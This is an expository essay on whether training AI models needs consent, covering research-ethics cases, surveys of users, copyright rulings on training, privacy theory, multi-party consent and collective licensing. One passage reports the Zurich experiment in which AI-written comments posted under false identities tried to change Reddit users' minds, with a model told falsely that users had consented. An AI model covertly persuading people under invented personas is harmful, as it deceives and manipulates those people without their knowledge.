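Taken literally, the Havasupai consent form probably covered the research on schizophrenia but hardly covered the research on migration. The case settled, so no court decided what the form allowed. A reviewer who knew what the members had been told could have stopped the extra studies or sent the researchers back to ask for consent again. The migration research also affected members who had given no blood, because it traced the tribe's ancestors to Asia, whereas the Havasupai hold that they originated in the canyon. One donor couldn't decide for the whole tribe whether to investigate its origins, which is partly why many Indigenous peoples now claim authority over data as groups.

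### What users think, and what happened on Reddit

Most people who post online have never signed a research consent form. *"Participant" Perceptions of Twitter Research Ethics* (Fiesler and Proferes, 2018) surveyed 268 Twitter users. About three in five had not known that researchers used public tweets, and around 65 percent thought researchers should not use them without permission. But their answers depended on how the tweets would be used. They were less bothered by a computer analysing their tweets among millions of others than by a person reading them, and they disliked the idea of a paper quoting them by username.

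Both sides of the argument over AI can use that finding. Training closely resembles the use that bothered people least, in which software processes one tweet among millions, but these users were thinking of academic studies, not commercial products. In a later study, Gilbert, Vitak and Shilton (2021) gave American Facebook users descriptions of various research projects. The users' comfort depended on the researcher's field, the type of content, the purpose and whether people knew about the collection. Neither survey covered the training of commercial models, and Fiesler and Proferes called theirs exploratory, so it would be rash to infer from them what users think of training.

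People's behaviour is harder to interpret than their survey answers. When Hudson and Bruckman (2004) entered online chat rooms and invited people to opt in to a study, only four of 766 did. But few of the others are likely to have thought hard about the study, and most had come to the room to chat.

In 2025 users, moderators and an ethics committee disagreed sharply over an experiment on Reddit. Researchers at the University of Zurich wanted to know whether AI could change people's minds. For about four months they posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They used false identities, including those of a rape survivor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some replies, they first had a model guess the other person's age, gender, politics and other traits from old posts. They falsely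 stated in that model's instructions that the users had given informed consent.

The forum's rules forbid undisclosed AI comments, and its moderators learned of the experiment only afterwards. They complained to the university and asked it to prevent publication. Many users were furious. The researchers replied that they had checked every comment for harm and that warning people would have ruined the experiment.

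The university's ethics committee had seen the plan in advance. It called the project exceptionally challenging and gave the researchers non-binding advice to inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules. After the complaint, the university warned the lead researcher but initially judged the risks minimal and a ban on publication disproportionate. Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish.

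The moderators' objection has more weight than one person's dislike of being studied, because members had joined the forum on the understanding that AI accounts had to identify themselves. Moderators aren't elected, though, and they couldn't have consented for millions of members even if the researchers had asked. The experiment was also more intrusive than training, because it involved lying to people in the middle of their conversations. The committee had identified much of the problem beforehand, but it could only advise.

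### Review of commercial training

A developer that trains a model with its own money generally falls outside the Common Rule. Building a product may also fall outside the rule's definition of research, which is a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. Even if Congress extended the rule to every AI company, its exemption for public information would cover most crawled pages.

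The waiver conditions would be more useful. If an outside board applied them to Amazon's training on Twitch chat, Amazon would struggle to show that asking for consent was impracticable, because Twitch could easily ask viewers with an on-screen message. Amazon could argue that hardly anyone would agree. The Danish researchers had a reasonable version of that argument, since a study of volunteers alone might give misleading results about mental illness. Amazon would need to show that a model trained only on willing users' messages wouldn't work, not merely that it would have fewer messages to train on.

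The sick friend is a better candidate for a waiver, because Twitch has no way to reach her. But the board would ask why Amazon needs her name. The Cologne court accepted that anonymised data would give Meta a worse assistant, but to get a waiver a developer would have to show that the project is impracticable without identifiers, which is harder. If boards treated a streamer's opt-out as they treat a refusal of broad consent, nobody could later waive the requirement for her consent on the grounds that her videos turned out to be valuable.

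But a board could not look at each item. The HeLa panel took eleven years to evaluate 98 requests about one genome. For a web crawl, reviewers would have to approve the method instead, including which sites the developer uses and how it removes medical details and children's photographs. They could also check random samples, as Hong and colleagues did with CommonPool. This kind of review would identify scanned passports more reliably than a father's objection to questions about his mood.

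Medical boards also review a particular study, with a stated question and a named person in charge. The Virginia father knew which university to complain about, and the Havasupai knew whom to sue. Someone whose photograph is in a crawl may not know which of several developers copied it. A board can compare a schizophrenia study with a consent form about diabetes, but the developer of a general-purpose model can't list what its customers will do with it. The board could still approve training for a narrower purpose, such as Twitch's automatic captions, and require a new application before anyone used the recordings to build a video generator.

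Companies would also need reviewers they can't ignore. The Common Rule lets an institution appoint its own board, with as few as one outside member, but federal regulators can suspend the institution's research if the board does its job badly. No regulator backs a company's internal ethics panel in this way, and the panel may be no more able to stop a project than Zurich's committee was.

Even a strong board that followed the Common Rule could not consider some of the most common complaints about AI. Under the rule, boards should not count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings, such as effects on public policy, among its risks. This limit is sensible, because otherwise a board could block research whose likely conclusions its members disliked. But it also means the board could not weigh an illustrator's fear of losing customers to a model, even though it would protect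 her medical details.

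## The case that training needs no one's consent

Some people think that developers, unlike a review board that waives consent, don't have to justify going without it. In their view, training on material that anyone can already see breaches no duty to the host, the author or the people described, so no one's consent is needed. Courts and legislatures have accepted parts of this view, mostly in copyright law.

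### Learning from published material

Someone who publishes an essay invites strangers to read it and can't control what they learn. A reader may remember its facts, adopt its ideas and write a better essay on the same subject without owing the author anything, because copyright doesn't protect facts or ideas. Search engines have also copied much of the public web since the 1990s without asking each site, and few people feel wronged. If a person may learn from everything on the open web, it is fair to ask why a developer's software may not.

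This is a good argument against authors who published their own work, but it is weaker against the people they wrote about, such as the friend whose illness a viewer mentioned in a Twitch chat. She didn't publish the news herself, so she can't have invited anyone to learn from it.

Helen Nissenbaum's point about moving information between settings also challenges the assumption that public information is free for any use. Her theory, *contextual integrity*, describes a flow of information by five features: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the terms on which it passes, such as in confidence or for sale. Every setting has norms about these features, and a flow that breaks them is suspect.

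In 2016, Danish researchers released data on nearly 70,000 users of the dating site OkCupid, including their usernames and their answers to intimate questions. The researchers defended the release by saying the data was already public. But the users had answered the questions for people they might date, and the release let anyone analyse the answers for any purpose.

Training can break norms in the same way. A woman who describes her miscarriage on an open support forum is writing for others who have had one, not for a company building a chatbot. But training on a press release violates nobody's expectations, and training on a recipe probably doesn't either. Contextual integrity therefore doesn't require consent for all public data, and it provides no simple way for a crawler to distinguish the forum post from the recipe.

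The theory has to account for changing norms. The Cologne court thought Facebook users could expect Meta to train on their posts once Meta had announced it. If expectations alone made a use acceptable, a company could justify almost any use by announcing it and waiting. Nissenbaum avoids this by also asking whether a new practice serves the purposes of the setting better than the old norms did. Training that improves automatic captions might well serve a livestreaming site, but training that makes people less frank would damage a support forum, however well the company had publicised it.

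### Implied licences and the Lake Balaton dolphins

A more cautious version of the argument is that copying needs permission, but authors give it by publishing without a barrier. Courts accepted something like this for search engines. In 2006 a judge in Nevada ruled against Blake Field, a writer who had sued Google for showing stored copies of his web pages. Field knew he could have stopped Google with a simple tag and chose not to, so the judge found that he had granted an implied licence. In 2010 Germany's Federal Court of Justice likewise held that an artist who put pictures online without blocking search engines had agreed to let them appear as thumbnails.

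Google tried a similar argument in Like Company's lawsuit over Gemini, claiming that publishers who leave their articles open implicitly license them for chatbot answers. According to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026), the dispute arose from a July 2023 article on Like Company's free website about Lake Balaton, which reported that a singer named Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium there. When someone later asked Gemini to summarise the article, Gemini described a pool 25 metres long and critics who feared the dolphins wouldn't adapt, neither of which was in the article.

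Advocate General Szpunar rejected this argument in his opinion of 3 November 2026. In the key passage, which Schrepel picks out, he notes that Google uses the same bots for search and for its chatbot. A publisher that blocks them may disappear from search results, so leaving them unblocked doesn't show that it agrees to the chatbot's use of its articles. Field, by contrast, could have refused stored copies and still appeared in searches. Szpunar's reason has less force where a site can refuse only AI uses, as Google-Extended allows. But a site owner who has never heard of Google-Extended hasn't agreed to anything by not using it.

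A chatbot's answer may be lawful even without a licence. According to the CJEU, Szpunar would consider whether the chatbot got around an effective barrier, such as a paywall, and whether its answer follows the article's expression so closely that the user no longer needs the original. He doubted that the dolphin summary followed the article that closely.

### Patterns and expression

Copying normally harms an author because someone reads, watches or hears the copy, and nobody does that during training. Software works out from the text which words tend to follow which, and the developer keeps the resulting numbers. The American law professor Matthew Sag calls this kind of copying *non-expressive use*, because it doesn't communicate the author's expression to anyone. An American appeals court accepted a similar argument in 2015, when it let Google scan more than 20 million books to make them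 searchable, even though readers could see short snippets.

Since 2019, Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act has let anyone use a work without the copyright owner's consent, as far as necessary, if the purpose is not to enjoy the thoughts or sentiments expressed in it or to let others enjoy them. The article lists data analysis as an example. Commercial developers can rely on the exception, and authors can't opt out. The exception doesn't apply where the use would unreasonably prejudice the copyright owner's interests, which may include copying a database that its owner sells for analysis. In 2024 Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs explained that a developer also falls outside the exception if it intends its model to reproduce the expression of particular works.

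Mining exceptions elsewhere differ mainly in who may use them and whether the rightholder can refuse:

| Exception | Who may use it | Can the rightholder refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 3 | Research organisations and heritage institutions, for scientific research | No |
| EU, Article 4 | Anyone with lawful access | Yes, by a reservation |
| Japan, Article 30-4 | Anyone whose purpose is not enjoyment of the work | No, but unreasonable prejudice rules the exception out |
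| Singapore, section 244 | Anyone with lawful access | No, and contracts can't exclude it |
| UK, section 29A | Anyone with lawful access, for non-commercial research | No, and contracts can't exclude it |

These are exceptions to copyright, so they don't remove any claim that the people described may have. In June 2023 Japan's privacy regulator warned OpenAI not to collect sensitive personal data without consent, even though the country's copyright law is among the most favourable to developers.

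Szpunar also discussed training, although he thought the questions about it were hypothetical, partly because the publisher's special right covers only "online use" of a press publication, and training isn't such a use. He accepted that training a language model involves copying works, but advised that the EU's mining exception generally permits it.

Exceptions in EU copyright law must also pass a *three-step test*. They must be confined to special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work and must not unreasonably prejudice the rightholder. Szpunar thinks that training passes, though, as Schrepel notes, he also accepts that a market for training licences already exists and that free training would reduce publishers' income from it. Publishers keep the right to opt out under Article 4. On the blog IPKat, *TDM exceptions (not just the three-step test) don’t allow all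 unlicensed AI* (2025) argues that the mining exceptions also have limits separate from the three-step test.

Szpunar's opinion does not bind the Court of Justice. The judges are deliberating, and no judgment had been reported by early December 2026. The European Copyright Society, a group of copyright scholars, had urged them to be cautious because the facts were so unclear.

The main problem with the argument from patterns is that models sometimes keep the expression as well. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books* (Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) tested models whose weights are public and found that they had not memorised most books, but that one version of Meta's Llama had memorised the first Harry Potter novel almost entirely. The Munich court that heard a case against OpenAI found that ChatGPT could reproduce the lyrics of nine German songs in response to simple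 requests, and held that the model itself contained copies of them.

*Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post, replies that training is still mining and that memorised passages are unintended errors. It compares them to *incidental inclusion*, the exception that covers, for example, a painting that happens to appear in the background of a film. The comparison seems strained when a user asks for a song and the model reproduces its lyrics. But models don't memorise long passages from most works, and developers can block many of the passages they do memorise, so memorisation is a strong objection to particular models and outputs but not to all training.

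A broader objection is that developers want the expression in a work. A model learns from a novel how to pace a scene and write dialogue, which it could not learn from a list of the novel's facts. The US Copyright Office observed in a May 2025 report that models learn how authors choose and arrange words. The Office concluded that some training may be fair use and some may not, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* notes.

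### Bartz, Kadrey and the market for books

American courts weigh four factors to decide whether copying is fair use: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the user copied, and the effect on the work's market. A use is more likely to be fair if it is *transformative*, meaning it has a new purpose or character.

Two judges in the same federal court in California ruled on the training of language models in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge Alsup found the training highly transformative and compared the model to a reader who wants to become a writer. The authors who sued feared that the model would flood the market with competing books. Alsup likened this to complaining that schools teach children to write well. He also allowed Anthropic to scan printed books it had bought. Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) notes that he did not allow it to build a library of pirated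 books.

Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled against thirteen authors whose books Meta had used to train Llama. He too called the use highly transformative, but he rejected the comparison with schoolchildren because no pupil can turn out endless competing books at almost no cost. He called the resulting harm *market dilution* and thought it would make training without permission unlawful in many cases. The authors lost because they had hardly argued this point. PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) emphasises that the record contained no evidence of market harm. The authors also couldn't show that Llama would reproduce more than about 50 words from any of their books.

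Chhabria was right that scale matters, since millions of generated books may overwhelm a market that can absorb a few thousand new writers a year. His theory is less convincing in explaining what Meta took from each author, because a developer could damage a novelist's sales with a model trained only on other people's romance novels, just as it could pick up an illustrator's style from her imitators.

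Both judges refused to count the licence fees that authors might have charged for training. Counting them would be circular, because anyone who relies on fair use could have paid instead, so every fair use would cause harm. This argument is harder to defend once developers buy licences, as Google did from Reddit. In 1994 an appeals court in New York counted lost fees when Texaco's scientists photocopied journal articles, because a workable system for licensing copies already existed. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rightholders, now relies on that decision in lawsuits against OpenAI in New York. It told the judge in October that a robust market for training licences exists, and that *Bartz* and *Kadrey* are poor guides.

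A federal appeals court first addressed the training question on 29 September 2026. Ross Intelligence, a now-closed start-up, built a legal search tool using material derived from the headnotes (short summaries of a judgment's points of law) in Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the court that Ross's use was not fair because it aimed to compete directly with Thomson Reuters and used the headnotes for "a highly similar purpose". Ross's tool showed users judgments, not headnotes, so the ruling also suggests that non-expressive copying isn't automatically fair.

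People disagree about what the decision means for chatbots. Madigan (2026) thinks the court's fair use analysis should worry generative AI defendants (*Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*). Authors Alliance, in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), thinks the court should have denied the headnotes protection and that its decision damaged fair use. The court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. A novelist and a chatbot company compete less directly than two legal search services do, so the ruling probably doesn't settle the novelist's case.

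The parties in *Bartz* settled, so no appeals court will review Alsup's ruling on training. On 5 November, Williams (2026) reported in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* that American courts had still not resolved whether developers may train on copyrighted work without permission.

### One item among billions

Even if authors have claims over training, each claim may be tiny. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. If it had divided a billion dollars equally among them, a 1,000-word blog post would have earned about nine cents. Removing the post would have made no measurable difference to the model. It is hard to see how a developer seriously wrongs someone by taking something worth so little.

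The philosopher Derek Parfit explained what is wrong with this kind of reasoning in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined a thousand torturers who each press a button that imperceptibly increases the pain of a thousand victims. Together, they cause agony. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. A developer has an even weaker excuse than one of his torturers, because it collects all the posts itself and so can't defend itself by pointing to the small effect of any single post.

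The small value of each item is also a reason to honour refusals. If leaving out one blog post makes no difference to a model, the developer loses almost nothing by excluding the post when its author objects. To justify ignoring refusals, developers would need to argue that too many people might refuse, and that argument depends on the combined value of the posts.

A post may matter a great deal to the person who wrote it even if it is worthless to the developer. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) showed that OpenAI's GPT-2 could output names, phone numbers and email addresses from its training data, including some that had appeared in only one document.

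For authors, though, the combined effect of many small uses is a better argument for payment than for individual consent. If a million novels together produce a model that ruins the market for novels, one novelist can't save her income by withdrawing her own work. She needs many others to refuse with her, or a share of what the developer earns.

### The cost of asking

The most practical objection to requiring consent is the difficulty of getting it. For the blog post worth nine cents, writing to its author would cost more than the post is worth, and so would the minute she spent reading the message. Many authors are dead or anonymous, or have forgotten what they wrote. Requiring their permission would mostly keep developers from using material whose authors wouldn't have minded. It would also favour the largest companies, which can afford lawyers and licensing deals.

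Asking for consent can also distort the data. *Impracticability of Informed Consent in the Registry of the Canadian Stroke Network* (Tu, Willison and colleagues, 2004) described a register that needed stroke patients' consent. About 7 percent of the patients who enrolled died in hospital, compared with 22 percent of those who did not enrol, partly because the sickest patients were hardest to ask. Anyone relying on the register would have thought strokes were much less deadly than they are. Training data taken only from willing authors might similarly include a lot of work by people who like AI, or who publish under open licences, and little by everyone else.

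The law gives these costs some weight. Szpunar accepts that individual licensing would involve considerable transaction costs, and European data protection law lets developers rely on legitimate interests instead of asking everyone for consent. Chhabria was less sympathetic and thought that if developers need copyrighted works as badly as they claim, they will find a way to pay for them.

Developers can already train some language models without asking strangers for permission. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) assembled eight terabytes of openly licensed or out-of-copyright text for *The Common Pile v0.1*. The models they trained on it performed about as well as Meta's first two generations of Llama at the same size. This shows that a rule requiring permission from authors would not end the training of language models. But those Llama models date from 2023, so the result doesn't show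 that anyone could build a leading model the same way in 2026.

Cost excuses a developer from asking for consent only where asking is actually expensive. A developer that can't ask can still leave out the support forum, remove telephone numbers and pay into a fund for authors. The Canadian researchers, like the Danish researchers who used blood spots, had a better excuse than a company that simply wants more data.

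### Lawful training can still wrong someone

A court or legislature may decide that training doesn't require consent because it thinks the author has no interest at stake, other people's interests matter more, or a duty to ask would cost too much to enforce. A court may also rule for the developer because the authors failed to prove their case, as in *Kadrey*. Only the first of these reasons suggests that the developer didn't wrong the author, and it doesn't cover the people she wrote about. A fair use ruling resolves a copyright dispute, not whether the developer broke a host's terms, exposed someone's illness or treated its own users badly.

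The philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a hiker caught in a blizzard who breaks into a stranger's locked cabin and burns the furniture to keep warm. The hiker does nothing wrong overall, because he would otherwise die. The emergency justified acting without permission, but the furniture still belonged to the cabin's owner, and nearly everyone thinks the hiker owes the owner for it.

Someone who accepts the arguments from cost and public benefit could compare developers to the hiker. On this view, developers may train on a novel without asking, but they owe the novelist something afterwards, perhaps money, or at least an honest answer about whether they used her book. Anyone who thinks training takes nothing from her will reject the comparison, and they would be right if the text were a press release. Another relevant difference is that the hiker had no way to reach the cabin's owner, whereas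 Amazon could have asked every Twitch streamer.

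## When the parties disagree: separate, unanimous and collective consent

Copyright licensing, privacy law and research ethics each have rules about who may give permission, and the rules differ even for a single photograph.

| | Copyright licensing | EU privacy law | US research ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may consent | The rightholder, or someone acting for it | The person the data is about, or a parent for a young child | The participant, though a review board may waive consent |
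| If nobody speaks | No licence, but an exception may allow the use, as EU law does for mining | No consent, but the developer may rely on legitimate interests | No study, unless it is exempt or a board waives consent |
| How specific consent must be | As broad or narrow as the licence | Specific to a purpose the developer has explained | One study, or described types of future research |
| Withdrawal | Only as the licence allows | At any time, for future use | At any time, though researchers may often keep what they have |
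| People whom others describe or depict | No say | Their own rights, whoever supplied the data | Protection only if they count as human subjects |

Researchers at Sony AI tried to satisfy all three when they built the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), a collection of photographs for testing whether image software works equally well for different groups of people. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) report in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* that every participant had to sign a consent form and every picture needed a copyright agreement signed by the rightholder. An independent review board approved the project before it started. The researchers used an image generator to paint over bystanders, who had not signed consent forms.

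Few projects go this far. *So-Fake* (2025), a study of faked pictures on social media, collected genuine photographs from public posts without asking the people in them. The researchers reasoned that the posts were public and that they had no direct contact with the account holders. They sought no ethics review, but people can write to them to have a picture removed.

### One wedding photograph, four rules

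Suppose a couple hire a photographer to make an album of their wedding. She uploads the pictures to a public gallery site so that they can choose. One picture shows the couple with a guest. The site permits AI training on everything it hosts, but the photographer has posted a valid reservation. The guest comes across the picture and objects to training. The couple have agreed only to an album, so they have neither permitted nor refused training.

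If the host decides, the developer may train on the picture. This rule is the easiest to follow because the developer has only one party to ask, but the host knows nothing about the wedding. The host may still have some legal basis for giving permission. If the photographer accepted terms that let the site sublicense her pictures for training, her reservation might not help her, because it removes a statutory exception but doesn't cancel a licence she has already given.

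If the most restrictive answer applies, the picture stays out of the training data. The developer doesn't have to work out whose interest is stronger, but someone still has to decide whose answers count, including whether a baker can object because his cake is in the picture.

Under a third rule, which follows from Hohfeld's account of consent, each party waives only its own claim. The host's permission gives the developer access to the host's servers, but the photographer's copyright claim remains, as do any privacy-law claims the couple and the guest have. The picture stays out of the training data under this rule too, but the developer can resolve the remaining claims one at a time by paying the photographer, asking the couple and cropping out the guest. The baker can't block the picture's use unless he has a claim of his own.

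The last rule gives the decision to whoever has the most at stake. If the guest has moved to escape a violent former husband and the caption names her new town, she clearly has the most at stake. If she just dislikes her expression, it may be the photographer, who sells pictures for a living, or the couple, whose wedding it was. In this case, it doesn't matter which of them decides, because none of them has agreed to training.

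The rules diverge once some of the answers change:

| Who refuses, if everyone else agrees | Host decides | Most restrictive answer wins | Each waives only its own claim | Most at stake decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The host | No training | No training | Training on a copy from the photographer | Training |
| The photographer | Training | No training | No training, unless a copyright exception applies | Depends on the threat to her income |
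| The guest | Training | No training | No training, unless she has no claim or the law overrides it | Depends on her reasons |

The first row is a strong argument against letting the most restrictive answer decide. The photographer, the couple and the guest all want to share the picture, and the photographer has the original on her laptop, but under that rule the gallery site could stop them. A host's refusal should control only copying from its own servers.

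The third rule best explains whom the developer would wrong, but not how strong each claim is. European data protection law settles that with part of the fourth rule, by requiring the guest's reasons for objecting to be weighed against the developer's reasons for continuing.

People seem to use a mixture of rules when they disagree with each other about photographs. Such and Criado (2015), in *Resolving Multi-party Privacy Conflicts in Social Media*, gave 50 volunteers ten scenarios each. The volunteers imagined being tagged in a group photo and chose which of their friends could see it. The researchers then told them that the others in the photo disagreed with their choice about one person, and asked whether they would give way.

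Letting the uploader decide, as most social media sites did, matched people's choices poorly. Majority voting did slightly better. Giving everyone a veto did better still, because people often gave way to someone who might suffer from the sharing. But a veto also blocked harmless pictures that one person only mildly preferred not to share, such as a photo of two friends in front of a monument. Such and Criado's own method matched people's choices best. It blocks sharing that would harm someone, allows harmless sharing that matters to someone, and otherwise follows the majority.

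These disputes were imagined, and they concerned showing a picture to an acquaintance rather than training a model on it. The method also infers how much people care from the strictness of their privacy settings, so anyone who knew this could win more disputes by choosing stricter settings. People could similarly exaggerate if a developer asked how much they had at stake, particularly if it offered to pay those who objected.

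### When one person's data reveals another

Cropping the guest out of the picture may not keep her attendance private. Her cousin might write a public post about the wedding that gives the date and the hotel, and mentions that the guest brought a new boyfriend.

Researchers call this *interdependent privacy*. *IDP-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models protect other people's information, defines it as a situation in which one person's privacy depends on what others decide to share. Someone who uploads her contact list exposes everyone on it. If an app records that two people are together, one person's location reveals the other's. Relatives of research participants have discovered that shared genetic data can expose them too.

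This complicates the rule that each party waives only its own claim. To offer a developer permission from everyone concerned, the cousin would have to consult the guest and the boyfriend. For an address book with 300 entries, she would have to consult all 300 people.

People seem to look after each other's information less carefully than their own, which makes it harder to leave the decision to the cousin. *If You Can't Beat them, Join them* (2017), a study of apps that connect to people's cloud storage, cites earlier research in which people valued their own personal information much more than their friends'. According to *IDP-Bench*, to protect others someone must realise that she is passing on data, recognise that other people have a stake in it, and then act on that. The cousin may fail at the first step if she doesn't know that companies train on her posts. *IDP-Bench* also cites a study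 which found that making people more aware of the consequences can reduce what they disclose about others, so a warning when someone uploads a contact list might help.

People can often reach agreement if they are asked. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which participants negotiated over their privacy preferences and reached agreement in 97.5 percent of scenarios, taking just over three minutes on average. Negotiating for that long is reasonable for a wedding album, but not for every picture in a web crawl.

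### The cost of unanimity

Suppose the photographer, the couple and the guests are all willing to answer, and the developer needs every one of them to agree. If *n* people decide independently and each agrees with probability *p*, the chance that all of them agree is *pⁿ*. When *p* is 0.9, that chance is about 35 percent for ten people and about 0.2 percent for a picture of 60 guests.

Small changes in *p* can greatly change the chance that everyone agrees. If ten people each agree with probability 0.99, all ten will agree about 90 percent of the time. But if the developer has only an 80 percent chance of reaching each person, and each is 90 percent likely to agree when asked, the chance that all ten agree falls below 4 percent.

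But guests at the same wedding talk to each other and often share opinions, so their decisions aren't independent, and unanimous consent is more likely than the formula predicts. If all ten always gave the same answer, the chance would be 90 percent. The true figure for ten friends is probably between 35 and 90 percent, but nobody has measured it for AI training.

Requiring unanimous consent would also skew a collection toward pictures of few people. If each person had a 90 percent chance of consenting, independently of the others, a developer would keep 90 percent of portraits of one person but only 35 percent of pictures of ten. That would leave fewer pictures of weddings, protests and football crowds to train on. FHIBE mostly avoided this problem by accepting only pictures with one or two consenting people, so it contains no pictures of consenting crowds.

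Even so, consent was expensive. Xiang and colleagues bought 28,703 images for nearly $308,500, an average of $10.75 each, and spent around $450,000 on quality checks, legal services and a data platform. They rejected 5,855 images, about a fifth, because of problems with consent or copyright forms. They removed another 3,848 because they suspected the people who submitted them were not the people shown. After dropping others for poor quality, they were left with 10,318 images, at a cost of more than $70 each. That doesn't include the time of the 25 researchers, engineers and managers who worked on the project.

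Those rejected forms show how much can go wrong even when people are paid and willing, but they aren't refusals, so they don't measure how often people would agree. At $10.75 an image, a collection the size of DataComp CommonPool would cost about $138 billion, although many of its images have no people in them and would need less paperwork.

According to the *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025), residents of Illinois, Texas, Washington and California could not take part, presumably because of those states' privacy laws. The collection is for testing, and its terms forbid training on it except to develop ways of detecting or reducing bias. Asking everyone for consent is easier for a test set of ten thousand pictures than for a training set of billions.

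Requiring unanimity also gives each person the power to hold out for more. A landowner whose field lies in the middle of a planned railway can demand far more than the field is worth, because the railway is useless without it. One wedding guest has much less bargaining power, since the developer can use another picture. The photographer then loses the licence fee, and any guests who wanted a share get nothing. Holdouts have more power when a developer can't easily find a substitute, such as when it needs the rights to a famous song with five writers.

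### Objections that should not be vetoes

Suppose the guest is a government minister, and the bride's father owns a construction company that has just won a large public contract. The minister has told parliament that the two have never met, but the photograph shows them sharing a toast. A veto would let either man keep the photograph out of an archive used to train journalists' search tools.

The public's interest in an official's conduct is a good reason to overrule the official's objection, as it is with a newspaper article about bribes. The same reason applies to a private employer who appears in a worker's account of unsafe machinery, but not to everyone else in the photograph. The bride has done nothing that the public needs to know about, and a developer could blur her face without losing evidence. The public's interest also doesn't remove the photographer's reservation. Even if a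 minister's objection fails, the developer still needs a licence from the photographer or an exception to copyright.

Letting developers decide which objections to overrule is also risky, since they benefit from finding that a picture is important. An accusation also isn't proof, and someone falsely accused of theft online has an unusually strong reason to keep it out of a model. An independent reviewer could ask what the picture or post shows about the person's public conduct, and whether the developer needs to identify anyone else.

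### Collective licences

A group can reach agreements that its members couldn't reach separately. Authors and composers have long used *collective management organisations*, which license many people's works together and share out the fees. A developer can then negotiate once instead of separately with each rightholder. The law professor Daniel Gervais and the lawyer Erin Finlay argue that these organisations are "uniquely equipped" to help rightholders earn money from AI (Gervais and Finlay (2026), in *Collective Management*). The paper comes from an American organisation that sells collective licences and so has an interest in this conclusion, but collective licensing does reduce negotiation costs.

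The simplest form of collective consent is voluntary. Britain's Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA) now offers a licence that covers training generative models, and it directs authors and publishers to the separate societies that represent them. Copyright Agency (2026), its Australian counterpart, reports that publishers are being asked to opt in. In a survey by the British authors' society ALCS, about 81 percent of respondents said they would welcome a collective licence, though 72 percent wanted to be able to opt out, as Publishers Weekly reported. The same survey found that 77 percent didn't know whether anyone had already used their work for AI.

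A voluntary scheme covers only those who know about it and join. Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* points out that small and independent creators are the least likely to do so, which leaves the catalogue incomplete. A collecting society may also have little bargaining power against an AI company that can license works from a few large publishers instead.

Germany's society for writers and publishers, VG WORT, instead treated its existing members as having agreed unless they objected. Its general meeting voted in June 2024 to add AI rights to the standard contract, and VG WORT (2024) then wrote to members giving them six weeks to object, with a final deadline of 29 November. The new clause lets companies and public authorities use members' work in their own internal AI systems, including for training. It does not let VG WORT license that work to developers of public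 chatbots.

A member who missed the letter might not expect that the clause also waives her copyright claims against licensees that use somebody else's AI system internally, even if its developer trained it on her work without permission. Members can still sell their own licences, and can withdraw particular rights with six months' notice before the end of a calendar year. VG WORT had a decent claim to speak for its members, because they had joined it and could vote at its meeting. But a vote to change a contract and an unanswered letter are much weaker evidence of consent than the separate offer HarperCollins made to its authors.

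When an author and a publisher disagree, VG WORT excludes the work from the licence if either of them objected in time. This works fairly well when two parties share the rights to a book and the licensee has plenty of other books to choose from. In its opinion on generative AI, the European Copyright Society (2025) instead calls for authors and performers to receive fair payment even when someone else has licensed a dataset containing their work. An author would then be paid if her publisher consented, but she would not gain the power to refuse.

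### Including people who never joined

An *extended collective licence* also covers rightholders who aren't members of the society granting it, unless they opt out. EU law allows this where getting permission from each rightholder is "typically onerous and impractical". On 8 December 2025, Denmark's culture ministry approved the country's first such licence for AI, for the society Tekst & Node. The licence covers literary works in AI tools that schools, companies and other institutions use internally (Foged 2026, *First extended collective licence approval for text and data mining*).

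A Danish novelist who wants nobody to train AI on her books may have to refuse twice, first by reserving her rights against text and data mining and then by opting out of the extended licence. If she doesn't reserve her rights, companies may mine her books without paying. If she reserves them but stays in the extended licence, institutions may use the books on fixed terms, and she is entitled to a share of the fees.

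The second step is hard to justify as consent. A national licence can't override the EU's mining exception, so, as Wolters Kluwer notes, it can operate only where rightholders have already opted out of that exception. The scheme therefore treats the novelist's refusal as a request for payment. Most authors may want payment. Danish organisations representing composers and publishers had recommended opting out, and many of their members may have done so to sell licences. But the German photographers' association FREELENS objects to the general assumption that authors want to license AI training, and says that many creators reject it outright.

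Spain's government proposed an extended licence for generative AI in November 2024 but withdrew the draft two months later after authors' organisations opposed it. A *statutory licence* would also remove the opt-out, leaving authors with only a right to payment. The European Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026) records a vote of 460 to 71 for a resolution calling for clearer rules. According to Wolters Kluwer, the resolution favours voluntary collective agreements by sector.

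In *Antrag 14 Rechteeinräumung zum Training großer Sprachmodelle (KI)* (2024), a motion for its members' meeting, the German visual artists' society VG Bild-Kunst described the choice between exercising AI rights individually and collectively as fundamental. Even if the wedding photographer joined and voted for a collective licence, the society could license only her copyright. It would have no authority from the bride or the guest, who couldn't join because they took no pictures.

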